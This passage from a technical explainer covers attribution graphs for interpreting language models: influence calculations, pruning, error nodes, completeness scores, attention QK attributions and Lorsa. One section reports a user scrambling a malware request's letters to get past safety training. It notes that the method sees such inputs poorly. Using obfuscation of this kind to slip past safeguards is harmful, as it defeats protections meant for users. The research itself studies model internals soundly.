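| Target | Incoming edges | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| $s$ | 2.0 from $E$ | 2.0 |
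| $t$ | 1.2 from $s$, 0.5 from $E$, 0.3 from $e_1$ | 2.0 |
| $Y$ | 3.0 from $t$, 1.0 from $s$, 1.0 from $e_2$ | 5.0 |

Feature $t$ has a threshold of 1.0. Its pre-activation of 2.0 is above that, so its activation is also 2.0.

In total, $s$ contributes 2.8 of the output's 5.0. Its direct edge contributes 1.0. It also supplied 1.2 of the 2.0 that $t$ received, or 60%, so 60% of the edge from $t$ to $Y$, which is 1.8, is attributed to $s$ as well.

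Switching $s$ off would lower the output by more than that. Without the 1.2 from $s$, the pre-activation of $t$ would be 0.8, below its threshold, so $t$ would switch off too. The output would fall by 4.0, leaving only the 1.0 from $e_2$. The edges describe exactly what the local replacement model did on this prompt, but they don't always predict what it would do if something changed.

### Influence along every path

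Real graphs have too many paths to follow by hand, so Ameisen and colleagues calculate each node's influence along all paths at once. They take the absolute value of every edge and divide it by the sum of the absolute values of all edges into the same target, so each node's inputs add up to 1. In the toy graph, $t$ gets 0.60 from $s$, 0.25 from $E$ and 0.15 from $e_1$. The output gets 0.60 from $t$ and 0.20 each from $s$ and $e_2$. Feature $s$ gets 1.00 from $E$.

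The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. Three paths lead from $E$ to $Y$:

- through $s$ alone, $1.00 \times 0.20 = 0.20$;
- through $t$ alone, $0.25 \times 0.60 = 0.15$;
- through $s$ and then $t$, $1.00 \times 0.60 \times 0.60 = 0.36$.

Together they give $E$ an influence of 0.71. The same method gives these results for all the nodes:

| Node | Calculation | Influence on $Y$ |
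|---|---|---|
| $E$ | 0.20 + 0.15 + 0.36 | 0.71 |
| $t$ | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| $s$ | 0.20 + 0.60 × 0.60 | 0.56 |
| $e_2$ | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| $e_1$ | 0.15 × 0.60 | 0.09 |

Counting only the direct edge from $s$ would make $s$ look no more important than $e_2$. The values for $E$, $e_1$ and $e_2$ add up to 1 because every path starts at a node without inputs. The scores that measure how much of a graph depends on errors use this split.

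For a full graph, the shares go into a matrix $\bar{A}$ with one row per target and one column per source. The entries of $\bar{A}$ are the paths of one step, those of $\bar{A}^2$ are the paths of two steps, and so on. The influence matrix adds them all up:

$$B = \bar{A} + \bar{A}^2 + \bar{A}^3 + \cdots = (I - \bar{A})^{-1} - I$$

In the toy graph, the entry for $E$ and $Y$ is 0 in $\bar{A}$, 0.35 in $\bar{A}^2$ and 0.36 in $\bar{A}^3$. All higher powers are zero because no path is longer than three steps. A graph usually has several output nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues average a node's influence over them, weighting each output by its token's probability.

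Stopping the sum early shows how much influence travels along short paths, which is a measure of how complicated a graph is. For one analogy prompt about capitals, the average path from the input to the output had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders.

Influence scores don't reflect whether an edge is positive or negative. A node that receives +3 from one source and −2 from another has a pre-activation of 1, but the sources get shares of 0.6 and 0.4. A feature that worked against the chosen answer can therefore rank as high as one that supported it. Ameisen and colleagues mention the alternative of setting negative edges to zero, which would produce a different ranking.

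### Pruning

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Dunefsky and colleagues reduced their graphs by keeping the strongest inputs of a feature, then the strongest inputs of those, and so on. At every step, this search can drop a node that has many weak connections. Ameisen and colleagues instead ranked all nodes by influence, which adds up all of a node's paths, and kept the top nodes that together account for 80% of the total.

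The influences in the toy graph add up to 2.16. $E$ and $t$ together account for 61% of that, and adding $s$ brings the share to 87%, so an 80% threshold keeps these three nodes and removes both error nodes. The total is more than 1 because a path counts once for each node on it, so keeping 80% of the influence doesn't mean explaining 80% of the output.

The algorithm then recalculates influence within the smaller graph and ranks the edges by score. An edge's score is its share of the target's input multiplied by the target's influence, so a strong edge into an unimportant feature ranks low. The algorithm keeps the highest-scoring edges that together make up 98% of the total score. In the toy graph, all five remaining edges are kept.

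On real prompts, the default settings leave about a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges. Completeness, which is roughly the share of the important nodes' inputs that does not come from errors, drops by about 20% when removed nodes count as errors. Ameisen and colleagues give figures for a prompt about another acronym:

| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
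| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Going from 55 nodes to 137 raises completeness by 0.13, while the next 99 nodes add only 0.04. The table doesn't show where to stop. Ameisen and colleagues call their thresholds arbitrary and say they set them by hand, as a compromise between keeping important paths and keeping the graph readable. Many pruned graphs still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

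### Supernodes

Researchers then combine features with the same role into supernodes to make a diagram. In the acronym example below, three features are active on the word "Digital", and they respond to "digital" in different contexts or with different capitalisation. These differences don't matter when the model only needs the initial D, and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes, so the researchers treat them as one unit.

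There is no fixed rule for this grouping. Ameisen and colleagues group features that are active in similar contexts, promote similar tokens or have similar edges, depending on the claim they want to illustrate. They prefer groups whose members promote one another and push later nodes in the same direction. They also tried clustering features automatically, by decoder vectors or by graph edges, but no method produced all the groups they needed.

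The edge between two supernodes is a weighted average of the edges between their members. Members that get most of their input from outside their own group have more weight in the average.

Some features fit their supernode's label only on the prompt being studied. One feature in a supernode for Michael Jordan is more active on the word "synergy" than on his name. Ameisen and colleagues included it because it had a relevant role on that prompt. This is reasonable for explaining a single output, but the label may be wrong for the same features on other text.

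### An acronym ending in "DAG"

Ameisen and colleagues gave the 18-layer model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and it continued with "DAG". Because the organisation is fictional, the model probably had to assemble the acronym from the words. "DAG" is a single token for this model, so one graph covers the whole answer.

The graph has three main paths, one for each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path starts with features for the word itself, which activate features at the last position that promote the word's initial in the right place within the acronym. The researchers gave these features labels such as "say D_" and "say _A", where the underscore stands for any letter. The path from "Analytics" continues through "say DA_" and "say DAG" to the output, and all of its "say" features are in layer 13 or later.

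The words and the output are at different positions, so attention heads have to carry information from the words to the output. Their OV parts write it into the residual stream at the last position, where the MLPs amplify it. Each word also has a direct edge to the output that passes only through attention heads.

Two other groups of features raise the logit of "DAG". One is active inside acronyms in general, and the other is active on an N at the start of an acronym. The model needs both because it has to produce an acronym and the N is already there.

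"National" has hardly any influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the heads attend, which the graph can't show. So its low score doesn't mean that the word had no effect on the model.

Anyone with the same transcoder could repeat the calculation that produced the features, edges and ranking in this example. The researchers chose the prompt and the pruning threshold, and they named and grouped the features. Their "say D_" group has six features, while "say _A" has only one. When they suppressed a word's features in the original model, the features for its initial also became weaker, which supports this part of the diagram.

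### Building a graph with circuit-tracer

For open models, *circuit-tracer* automates all the steps that produce the pruned graph. The user chooses a model and a set of transcoders, enters a prompt, and sets the shares of node and edge influence to keep. The user can also specify a score to explain, such as the difference between two logits, which earlier circuit studies used.

Hanna and colleagues tested the library on models with up to 14 billion parameters. Transcoders are often much larger than the model they imitate, so the program keeps the decoders on disk and loads them as needed. This lets Gemma-2-2B fit on the free GPUs on Google Colab. On Neuronpedia, users can trace two models without programming.

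In the interface, the user clicks on a node to see its strongest inputs and outputs, the texts on which the feature is most active, and the tokens it promotes. The user then writes a label, pins the nodes that seem important and groups them. Hanna and colleagues describe labelling and grouping as "highly manual" and see this as an obstacle to combining many graphs into an account of a whole task.

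### How far the labels and diagrams can be trusted

Features near the input and the output are the easiest to label, and often correspond to one word or a few related ones. Features in the middle layers are more abstract. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from labels a language model had written, but found human labels more reliable.

Human labels can be wrong too. Researchers can check the label of an arithmetic feature strictly by testing the feature on every pair of two-digit numbers. Ameisen and colleagues found several of their own mistakes this way. They had labelled one feature as representing sums that end in 5, but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 and one ending in 9. For features about refusals or unknown people, no complete list of cases exists, so similar mistakes are harder to detect.

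The published diagrams also leave out some features that survive pruning. Ameisen and colleagues omit features they consider necessary but boring, such as those that only indicate that the prompt is a maths problem, and they deliberately don't measure how much of the behaviour the remaining diagram explains. The completeness figures therefore apply to the pruned graph, not the simplified diagram most readers will see.

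Some researchers have tried to replace judgement with rules. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* is one such attempt, but its evidence is limited to Gemma-2-2B and short factual prompts. Hanna and Ameisen had the narrower aim of finding planning features. They used prompts like "Someone who handles financial records is", where a model has to represent the upcoming word "accountant" to continue with "an" instead of "a". Their program counted a feature as a planning feature if it was active on the prompt's last word and either promoted the planned word or had that word in five of its ten most activating texts. The program found much the same features as a manual search. A similar rule for rhymes was fairly precise but missed many relevant features.

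With rules like these, researchers can analyse hundreds of graphs in the same way. But they have to know what to look for before writing the rules, so they must choose a task first, which they don't need to do to build the graph itself.

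## Error nodes: what the transcoder fails to capture

The local replacement model matches the original only because the researcher adds back what the transcoder missed. Each correction is an error node in the graph, with one for each MLP layer at each token position.

### Where a trace stops

An error node holds the MLP's true output vector minus the transcoder's reconstruction. If an MLP writes (3, 1) to the residual stream and the transcoder's active features add up to (2, 1), the error node holds (1, 0). The layer still writes (3, 1), but only (2, 1) of it comes from features.

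An error's outgoing edges follow the same formula as a feature's, so a researcher can easily calculate which features the error raised or lowered, and by how much.

An attribution graph does not trace an error node back to its causes. To find what activated a feature, the researcher measures how much each earlier node contributed in the direction of the feature's encoder vector, but an error node has no encoder vector. The error depends on the residual stream through all the MLP's neurons and all the transcoder's thresholds at once, so tracing it further back would mean going through the nonlinear MLP, which the transcoder was meant to avoid. Ameisen and colleagues instead treat the error as a constant, so error nodes "pop out of nowhere", as they put it.

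Error nodes are also hard to label. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts that activate it, but an error vector belongs to one position in one prompt, so there are no other texts to read.

Marks and colleagues had earlier used sparse feature circuits to study behaviours such as subject-verb agreement. Those circuits connect features from sparse autoencoders, which also reconstruct a model's activity imperfectly. Ameisen and colleagues list error nodes as one difference between their graphs and the earlier transcoder graphs of Dunefsky and colleagues.

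Adding the errors back doesn't give the transcoder the features it lacks. Researchers train the transcoder once for all text, so a concept it failed to learn has no feature on any prompt that involves it. Each graph fills the gap with a constant measured on that one prompt. Suppose the transcoder has no feature for a rare disease, and an MLP maps the disease's name to its symptoms. Changing the name would change the MLP's output in the original model, but in the local replacement model the symptoms are in the error vector, which stays fixed whatever changes earlier in the graph. Another prompt about the disease would have a new error vector but still no feature.

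### Two scores for the size of the gap

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores, the replacement score and the completeness score, to measure how much a graph depends on errors. Both use each node's influence on the output along all paths. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives both formulas for a graph with one output node $Y$.

Every path to the output starts at a token or at an error node, because no other nodes lack inputs. The replacement score is the share that starts at tokens:

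$$\text{Replacement} = \sum_{e \in \text{tokens}} B_{Y,e}$$

where $B_{Y,e}$ is the influence of token $e$ on the output. In the toy graph from the previous section, the token $E$ has an influence of 0.71, and the two error nodes have 0.20 and 0.09. The replacement score is 0.71.

The completeness score looks at one step at a time. For each node $v$ that has inputs, let $f_v$ be the share of its input that doesn't come directly from an error node. The score is the average of these shares, weighted by each node's influence on the output, $w_v$:

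$$\text{Completeness} = \frac{\sum_v w_v f_v}{\sum_v w_v}$$

The output itself has a weight of 1. In the toy graph, this gives:

| Node | Share not from errors | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s$ | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| $t$ | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| $Y$ | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Sum | | 2.16 | 1.87 |

The completeness score is 1.87 / 2.16, or about 0.87. It is higher than the replacement score because it gives partial credit. Feature $t$ gets 15% of its input from an error, but the other 85% still counts. The replacement score counts only paths that go all the way back to a token.

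The score depends on which nodes are averaged. Zhuo and colleagues include only features and the output. If the average also included tokens and error nodes, counted as fully explained because they receive no input from error nodes, the same toy graph would score 0.91.

The two scores are closely related. Imagine walking backwards from the output and choosing each input with a probability equal to its share, until the walk reaches a node without inputs. The replacement score is the chance of ending at a token. The weights in the table are the chances of passing through each node, so their sum, 2.16, is the average number of steps. It follows from the definitions that

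$$1 - \text{Replacement} = \text{average steps} \times (1 - \text{Completeness})$$

In the toy graph, 0.29 is 2.16 times 0.134, so a small loss at each step can add up to a large loss over a long path.

Pruning can hide this loss from a reader who sees only the diagram. In the toy graph, 29% of the influence on the output starts at error nodes, but pruning at the default threshold removes all of them.

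### Cross-layer and per-layer scores on one prompt

Ameisen and colleagues give both scores for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone". Each set of transcoders had 10 million features. The last column follows from the formula above, assuming the same definition of completeness:

| | Replacement | Completeness | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
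| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.61 | 0.80 | about 2.0 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.37 | 0.78 | about 2.9 |

At each step, the cross-layer transcoder loses 20% to errors and the per-layer transcoder loses 22%. The per-layer graph has longer paths, so more of them end at an error before they reach a token. On this prompt, the cross-layer transcoder's advantage therefore comes mostly from shorter paths and only slightly from smaller losses per step.

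One prompt is little evidence, but Ameisen and colleagues also computed average scores on 260 ordinary text passages. Moving from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders again improved the scores most, and adding features also helped, with diminishing returns.

These scores are a more lenient test than running the full replacement model, where one bad reconstruction can distort everything computed after it. The scores come from a graph in which the researcher has already corrected every error, so they measure how much correction was needed.

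### Giving the difficult layers more features

Zhuo and colleagues, most of them at ByteDance, studied where the errors occur. They trained cross-layer transcoders on Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 36 layers, using 32,768 features per layer, or about 1.2 million in total. They measured error as the percentage of variance in the MLP outputs left unexplained, which is 0% for a perfect reconstruction and 100% for one that always gives the average output.

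They first allowed ten active features at every layer. The unexplained variance was about 5% to 12% in the first few layers, rose to over 40% in layers 15 to 19, and fell below 4% in the last layer. Ameisen and colleagues find the more abstract features in the middle layers, so the transcoder misses the most where someone tracing a prompt would most want to see the intermediate steps.

Their method, Cross-Layer TopK, instead sets one limit on active features for the whole model. For each token, it multiplies every feature's score by the length of its decoder vectors, ranks the features of all layers together, and keeps the top 360. That is the same total as ten per layer, but more features can be active in the layers where they reduce the error most. Most of layers 10 to 22 had 12 to 14 active features each, while layer 36 had 0.9 on average. A cross-layer feature writes to all later layers,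 so features from earlier layers can reconstruct part of the last layers' output.

A better distribution of features improved reconstruction only slightly. Unexplained variance fell from 27.64% to 27.07% overall. It fell by only 1.3 to 1.6 points in the middle layers (15 to 19) and rose in each of the last nine layers.

Zhuo and colleagues then built graphs for 100 prompts with each of four methods. JumpReLU is the activation function from Anthropic's original recipe, and BatchTopK sets one budget for a whole batch of tokens:

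| Method | Active features per token | Unexplained variance | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.17% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Per-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.64% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK | 289 | 29.04% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.07% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

Cross-Layer TopK has the best scores, though the table has no error bars. The completeness scores are all within 0.013 of one another, but the replacement scores differ more. The share of influence that starts at errors is about 9% lower for Cross-Layer TopK than for Per-Layer TopK (0.383 versus 0.423), while the unexplained variance is only 2% lower.

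The unexplained variance and the influence of the errors can change independently because an error influences the graph only if it affects a later feature or the output. An error vector that is at right angles to the encoder vector of every later feature and has no effect on the output adds to the unexplained variance but has no influence. A small error can have a large influence if many later features are sensitive to its direction.

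JumpReLU is a clearer example, with the worst reconstruction in the table but the second-best replacement score. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to its 452 active features, which give influence more routes that avoid the error nodes. The comparison may be unfair to JumpReLU, since better tuning might have narrowed the gap. In their run, 41% of its features had stopped activating, against about 3% for the TopK methods, and they found it sensitive to the strength of the sparsity penalty. They also used a different penalty from Anthropic's.

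### Why scores from different papers don't rank the methods

Draye and colleagues report a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness score of about 0.95 for the transcoders they trained with CLT-Forge on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. Both scores are higher than those of Zhuo and colleagues, but this is not good evidence that CLT-Forge trains better transcoders.

One large difference is the language model. GPT-2 small has 12 layers and Llama 3.2 1B has 16, while Qwen3-8B has 36. A deeper model allows longer paths, which lower the replacement score even when each step loses the same share. Other researchers' scores for GPT-2 suggest that the model matters a great deal. Lindsey and colleagues got 0.723 on it with per-layer transcoders that had a linear bypass, about twice what per-layer transcoders scored on the telephone prompt in Anthropic's 18-layer model.

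The choice of prompts also matters. Zhuo and colleagues removed easy cases by keeping a prompt only if the model predicted the right next token without being almost certain of it, and the token was rare in general text and hadn't appeared earlier in the prompt. Draye and colleagues don't describe a set of prompts in their evaluation. Their example graph, for the prompt 'The opposite of "large" is', has a replacement score of 0.77.

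Reconstruction quality doesn't explain the difference. The transcoders from CLT-Forge leave roughly 20% to 30% of the variance unexplained, about the same as the 27% on Qwen3-8B. A fair ranking would need the same language model, the same prompts and the same number of active features. The first two are easy to arrange, but the third is harder because some training methods, such as JumpReLU, can't fix the number of active features in advance.

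### A request that was almost all errors

Average scores on ordinary text can also be misleading about unusual text. Ameisen and colleagues describe a model that refuses a request for malicious software even though the user scrambled the request's letters and capitals, apparently to get past the model's safety training.

The graph contains features related to refusal at the tokens that open the model's reply. But on the scrambled words, almost all the nodes are error nodes, so the path back from the refusal ends there. The graph therefore doesn't show whether the model pieced the words together, reacted to a fragment such as "passwords", or treated the odd spelling itself as suspicious.

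Ameisen and colleagues don't find this surprising. The transcoder learned from typical text, and this prompt is very different. The same problem probably affects other inputs that are rare in the training text, such as uncommon languages, unusual file formats or deliberate attempts to confuse a model. Attempts to get around safety training are often deliberately strange, so the method may be weakest on some of the prompts that matter most to safety researchers.

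Researchers can at least see this failure. When a graph is full of error nodes, they have reason not to trust it, and Ameisen and colleagues use their scores partly to flag prompts that the method handles badly. Hanna and colleagues similarly warn users of their library that a graph may miss important mechanisms when much of the influence starts at error nodes.

### Missing features or noise

An error vector could contain concepts that the dictionary lacks, or it could be a residue with no particular meaning. These two cases would need different fixes, and neither score distinguishes them. Indirect evidence from these studies suggests that a good part of the error is meaningful.

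The model refused the scrambled request, so information about the request must have travelled from the scrambled words to the reply. Since nearly all the nodes on those words are errors, some of that information was probably in the error vectors. Ameisen and colleagues call such unobserved parts of the computation "dark matter" and attribute it partly to the limited size of their dictionaries.

Larger dictionaries reduce the error, as expected if missing features are part of the problem. Zhuo and colleagues found that doubling the number of features lowers the unexplained variance by about 11%, and that doubling the number of active features lowers it by about 9%. If the first trend continued, halving the unexplained variance would take a dictionary about 76 times as large, but this extrapolates far beyond their data, in which dictionary size varied only by a factor of four. More active features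 also make the graphs harder to read, because doubling them doubles the number of feature nodes.

Some of the error comes from features that the dictionary has but fails to activate. During training, BatchTopK picks the strongest features across a whole batch and leaves 26.98% of the variance unexplained. A single prompt has no batch, so the method switches to a fixed threshold for each feature. These thresholds are too high, especially for rare features, so the average number of active features drops from 360 to 289 and the unexplained variance rises to 29.04%. The dictionary is the same in both cases, so missing concepts can't explain the extra two percentage points.

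Cross-layer features and larger dictionaries have reduced the errors most, and Cross-Layer TopK adds a smaller improvement. The attempts described earlier to change the training target have been less successful.

Faster training would make larger dictionaries more practical. Cross-Layer TopK activates exactly 360 features per token, so a program can skip the decoders of all the others. Skipping them cut each training step from 1.03 to 0.36 seconds on 128 GPUs. Zhuo and colleagues have also released their transcoder's weights. The open cross-layer transcoders in Jacopin's study were for models of about 2 billion parameters or fewer, so this one lets outside researchers trace a considerably larger model.

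### What a perfect score would leave open

Even a transcoder with no errors could misrepresent the model. Suppose two concepts, A and B, always occur together in the training text, and an MLP reads B and writes C. A transcoder could learn a feature that reads A and writes C. Its output would be correct on all of that text, so there would be no error nodes and both scores would be 1. But the graph would show an arrow from A to C, even though the model has no such connection. The mistake would be detectable only on a prompt that contained A without B.

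Ameisen and colleagues note more generally that a transcoder with zero reconstruction error on its training text might still have learned a different function from the MLPs, and could fail badly on other inputs. The scores measure how much of the influence runs through features, not whether the model itself computes its output along those paths.

A change that makes the graph less accurate can raise the replacement score. In the Copenhagen example, the cross-layer transcoder merged a chain of seven features into features in layer 1. Merging steps tends to improve the score because a shorter path has fewer places where an error can enter. If the original model carried out those steps one after another, the higher score came partly from leaving them out.

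A graph can also score high and still be hard to understand. If researchers used all of the model's own neurons instead of transcoder features, they would reproduce the MLP outputs exactly and have no error nodes, but most of the nodes would be neurons that respond to several unrelated things.

The scores also cover only the MLPs. The frozen attention patterns produce no error nodes, so a graph can score well even when it misses a decisive step in attention.

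## What the graph leaves out: attention choices and silent features

An attribution graph treats attention patterns as fixed, so it can show what information a head moved from one token to another (the OV part), but not why the head attended to the first token (the QK part). It also omits every feature that was inactive on the prompt, even when the output depended on that feature staying inactive.

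### The "Aunt Sally" prompt

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". In the graph that Ameisen and colleagues computed, features for "Sally" at the name's first appearance have direct edges to the output and to features that promote "Sally" at the end of the prompt. The graph therefore traces the answer to the earlier "Sally", but it doesn't show why the attention heads attended to that word rather than to "visiting" or "sad", which also appeared earlier.

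Researchers had already explained this behaviour in much smaller models, with two attention layers and no MLPs. One head copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of "Sally" also records that "Aunt" came before. A head in the next layer, called an induction head, attends from the second "Aunt" to a position with that record and copies the name there. Ameisen and colleagues concede that their graph might count as "a kind of regression" from this earlier work.

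The sentence about Mary, John and the drink would probably cause the same problem. Four heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit influence where the name-copying heads attend, so a graph with frozen attention would show "Mary" reaching the last position but not what kept "John" from reaching it.

### A multiple-choice question

Induction is simple enough that a reader can guess the missing step. This is harder with a multiple-choice prompt that asks Haiku what year World War II ended and offers (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku answers "B". The graph traces this answer to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", to features that promote "B", and to the token "B" in the list of options. It doesn't show the key step of how the model recognised 1945 as the right year.

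Working by hand, Ameisen and colleagues found three features that seem to be active on the correct answer to multiple-choice questions. Interventions showed that these features play a crucial role. They guessed that the last position attends to the correct answer, 1945, because a "correct answer" feature is active there, and picks up the letter B from that position. They couldn't test this with the graph, and they noted a rival explanation in which the model gives "B" and "1945" a shared label and uses it to attend directly to the letter.

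They chose their published case studies partly because attention was not central to them. They say this limitation makes the graphs "essentially useless" on many other prompts. Newer work with the standard method has the same limitation. Hanna and Ameisen, for instance, note that the edges in their Qwen3 graphs are exact but don't account for a feature's effect on attention patterns.

### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

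In July 2025, Anthropic published a method for explaining the attention choices that the graph leaves out. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) uses "QK attributions", which split a head's attention score into contributions from pairs of features.

Suppose a head at position $q$ is deciding how much weight to give an earlier position $k$. It first computes a score from the residual streams at the two positions:

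$$s_{q,k} = x_q^{T}\, W_{QK}\, x_k$$

The matrix $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key weights. The score is linear in each stream separately, so if both streams are sums, the researcher can multiply them out. Kamath and colleagues write each stream as a sum of active features plus a bias $b$ and an error $\varepsilon$:

$$x_q = \sum_i a_i v_i + b + \varepsilon_q, \qquad x_k = \sum_j a_j v_j + b + \varepsilon_k$$

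where $a$ is a feature's activation and $v$ is its direction. The score then becomes

$$s_{q,k} = \sum_i \sum_j a_i a_j \left(v_i^{T} W_{QK}\, v_j\right) + \text{terms with } b \text{ or } \varepsilon$$

Each term in the double sum pairs one feature at the attending position with one at the attended position. As in Dunefsky and colleagues' formula for transcoders, the activations depend on the prompt, while the bracketed factor depends only on trained weights.

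In a made-up example, a feature for aunts has an activation of 2 at the second "Aunt". At "Sally", a feature for names of aunts and uncles has an activation of 3 and a feature for first names has an activation of 1. If the brackets are 0.5 and 0.2, the pairs contribute 3.0 and 0.4, and the score is 3.4. Without the feature for names of aunts and uncles, the score would be 0.4.

A function called softmax turns the scores of all positions into attention weights that add up to 1, so raising one position's score lowers the weights of the others. If the only other position in the example has a score of 1.4, "Sally" gets a weight of 0.88. If the other position's score rose to 3.4, the weight of "Sally" would fall to 0.50, although the explanation of its own score would be the same. To explain why a head attended to one token, a researcher may therefore have to explain why it didn't attend to the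 others. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the contributions at every position, including negative ones, but they have no automatic way to pick out the inhibitory effects that matter.

There are also many pairs. With 100 active features at each position, one attention score has 10,000 feature pairs, and a 100-token prompt has 5,050 pairs of positions per head. Kamath and colleagues rank the terms by size and read the largest. The earlier *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning* instead trained a mask to remove the feature pairs that the head doesn't need to reproduce its attention pattern.

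The bias terms are also informative. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) separates the average query and key from the parts specific to each token, which gives four terms. The term combining the average query with a token-specific key identifies tokens that the head favours regardless of which token is attending.

### Which heads carried an edge

An explanation of a head's attention helps only if the researcher knows that the head mattered. An ordinary attribution graph doesn't show which heads mattered, because each edge adds up all the routes between two features. The number of routes grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. In a model with 12 heads per layer, information can pass through any of the 12 heads at each layer or bypass them all. Three layers therefore allow 13 × 13 × 13 = 2,197 routes, without counting the token positions along the way.

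Kamath and colleagues avoided this by putting features at every layer, so that each edge spans only one. The part of the edge that runs through attention is then a sum with one term per head:

$$\sum_{h} a_s a_t \left(v_t^{T} O_h V_h\, v_s\right) \alpha_h$$

Here $s$ is the source feature, $t$ is the target feature, $O_h V_h$ is the OV part of head $h$, and $\alpha_h$ is the head's attention weight on the source's position. Each term is a "head loading", the amount that one head contributed to the edge.

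These graphs make attention visible, but their features come from sparse autoencoders on the residual stream rather than transcoders. The edges therefore run through the original MLPs again and are no longer linear, and Kamath and colleagues warn that the edges may be hard to interpret or apply only to the prompt at hand. Transcoders were meant to solve this problem. The team also tried two ways of putting features on the attention layers, but errors built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graphs.

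### What the repaired graphs showed

On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, a small set of attention heads carries the name to the end. Their scores combine two heuristics, one favoring any name and the other specifically favoring the name of an aunt or uncle. The team tested this by suppressing the "name of aunt/uncle" features at "Sally" only when calculating the chosen heads' scores, so the information those heads could carry stayed the same. Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts.

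The test required steering roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads. The researchers suspect that when one head stops attending, others in later layers take over, as backup heads did in the indirect-object circuit. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they had to steer fewer than half as many.

The graph also showed how "Sally" came to carry information about the aunt. At "Sally", features for first names interact with features on "Aunt" that mark a title before a name. This is more specific than the textbook account, in which the head simply looks one token back. Kamath and colleagues did not examine the role of position, though. In models with rotary embeddings, features alone can't account for position, because the embeddings add positional information to the attention score without storing it in the residual stream.

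For the multiple-choice question, QK attributions supported much of the earlier guess. The heads that carry the answer generally attend to "correct answer" features on any prompt, and do so more strongly when the context calls for a choice between options. The team weakened these features on option B and added them to A or C, which changed the model's answer. The team was less able to explain how the model identified 1945 as correct. The "correct answer" features receive input from features for 1945 and for the end of the war, but error nodes hide the connections between tokens.

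Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases, the features that signal a right or wrong statement get their input from fairly generic features on "banana", and the differences between the two sets of inputs don't explain the different answers. However, the input comes through different attention heads. "Concordance" heads attend to "banana" when the colour fits, and "discordance" heads attend to it when the colour doesn't. The QK attributions show that this happens because the pair banana and yellow raises the scores of the concordance heads and lowers those of the discordance heads, while banana and red does the opposite.

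Kamath and colleagues then took the yellow prompt and, in the attention calculation, strengthened one "red" feature and weakened one "yellow" feature. Haiku's answer flipped to "No". Changing the output of just one of these heads could also flip the answer. The same heads seem to check sums, since they respond differently to "18+5=23" and "18+6=23". The team found no clear evidence in either case that Haiku first works out the right answer and then compares it with the stated one. An analysis that left out the attention patterns would have missed the central step.

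These results come from a handful of prompts on a proprietary model. As of the 2025 joint review by Lindsey and colleagues, nobody had reproduced the attention extension on an open model.

### Replacing the attention layers

QK attributions use the model's own heads as units, and a head may be as poor a unit as a neuron. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) call the problem attention superposition, in which one head does several unrelated jobs and several heads share one job. They cite an attempt to interpret every head in GPT-2 that failed for more than 90% of them. If a job is spread over many heads, the attention pattern of any one of them can be misleading.

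Their remedy is Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention), which does for an attention layer roughly what a transcoder does for an MLP. He and colleagues, most of them in the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University, train it to predict the layer's output from the layer's input, using thousands of small heads. Each Lorsa head reads one direction of the residual stream and writes one direction. Its activation at position $i$ is

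$$z_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{i,j}\,(w_v \cdot x_j)$$

where $A_{i,j}$ is the attention weight from position $i$ to position $j$, and $w_v$ is the direction the head reads. Only the heads with the largest activations contribute to the output. The terms of the sum show which earlier tokens an activation came from.

| Per layer | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
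| Active Lorsa heads per token | 64 | 128 |
| Separate QK parts in Lorsa | 96 | 256 |
| Parameters, original | 2.25 million | 64 million |
| Parameters, Lorsa | 18 million | 512 million |

On the prompt "36+62=" in the Llama model, three Lorsa heads fetch the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 fits all three. In Pythia, one Lorsa head completes repeated phrases only when the next word is "you", which the original model does with two heads that contribute almost equally. About a quarter of the learned units are spread over several original heads in this way.

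He and colleagues also used a language model to score how well short descriptions captured Lorsa heads and sparse autoencoder features. Across Pythia's layers, Lorsa scored higher in six of 24 comparisons and lower in three, with no significant difference in the other 15. This suggests that Lorsa heads are about as easy to interpret as autoencoder features, at least in a small model.

Lorsa explains less about where a head attends than about what information it moves. Its heads share QK parts in groups of 64 or 128, because giving each head its own smaller QK part made the reconstruction much worse. Lorsa has 500 to 1,000 times as many heads as the original layer but only eight times as many QK parts, so it divides the information moved much more finely than the choice of where to attend. He et al. consider this a significant limitation.

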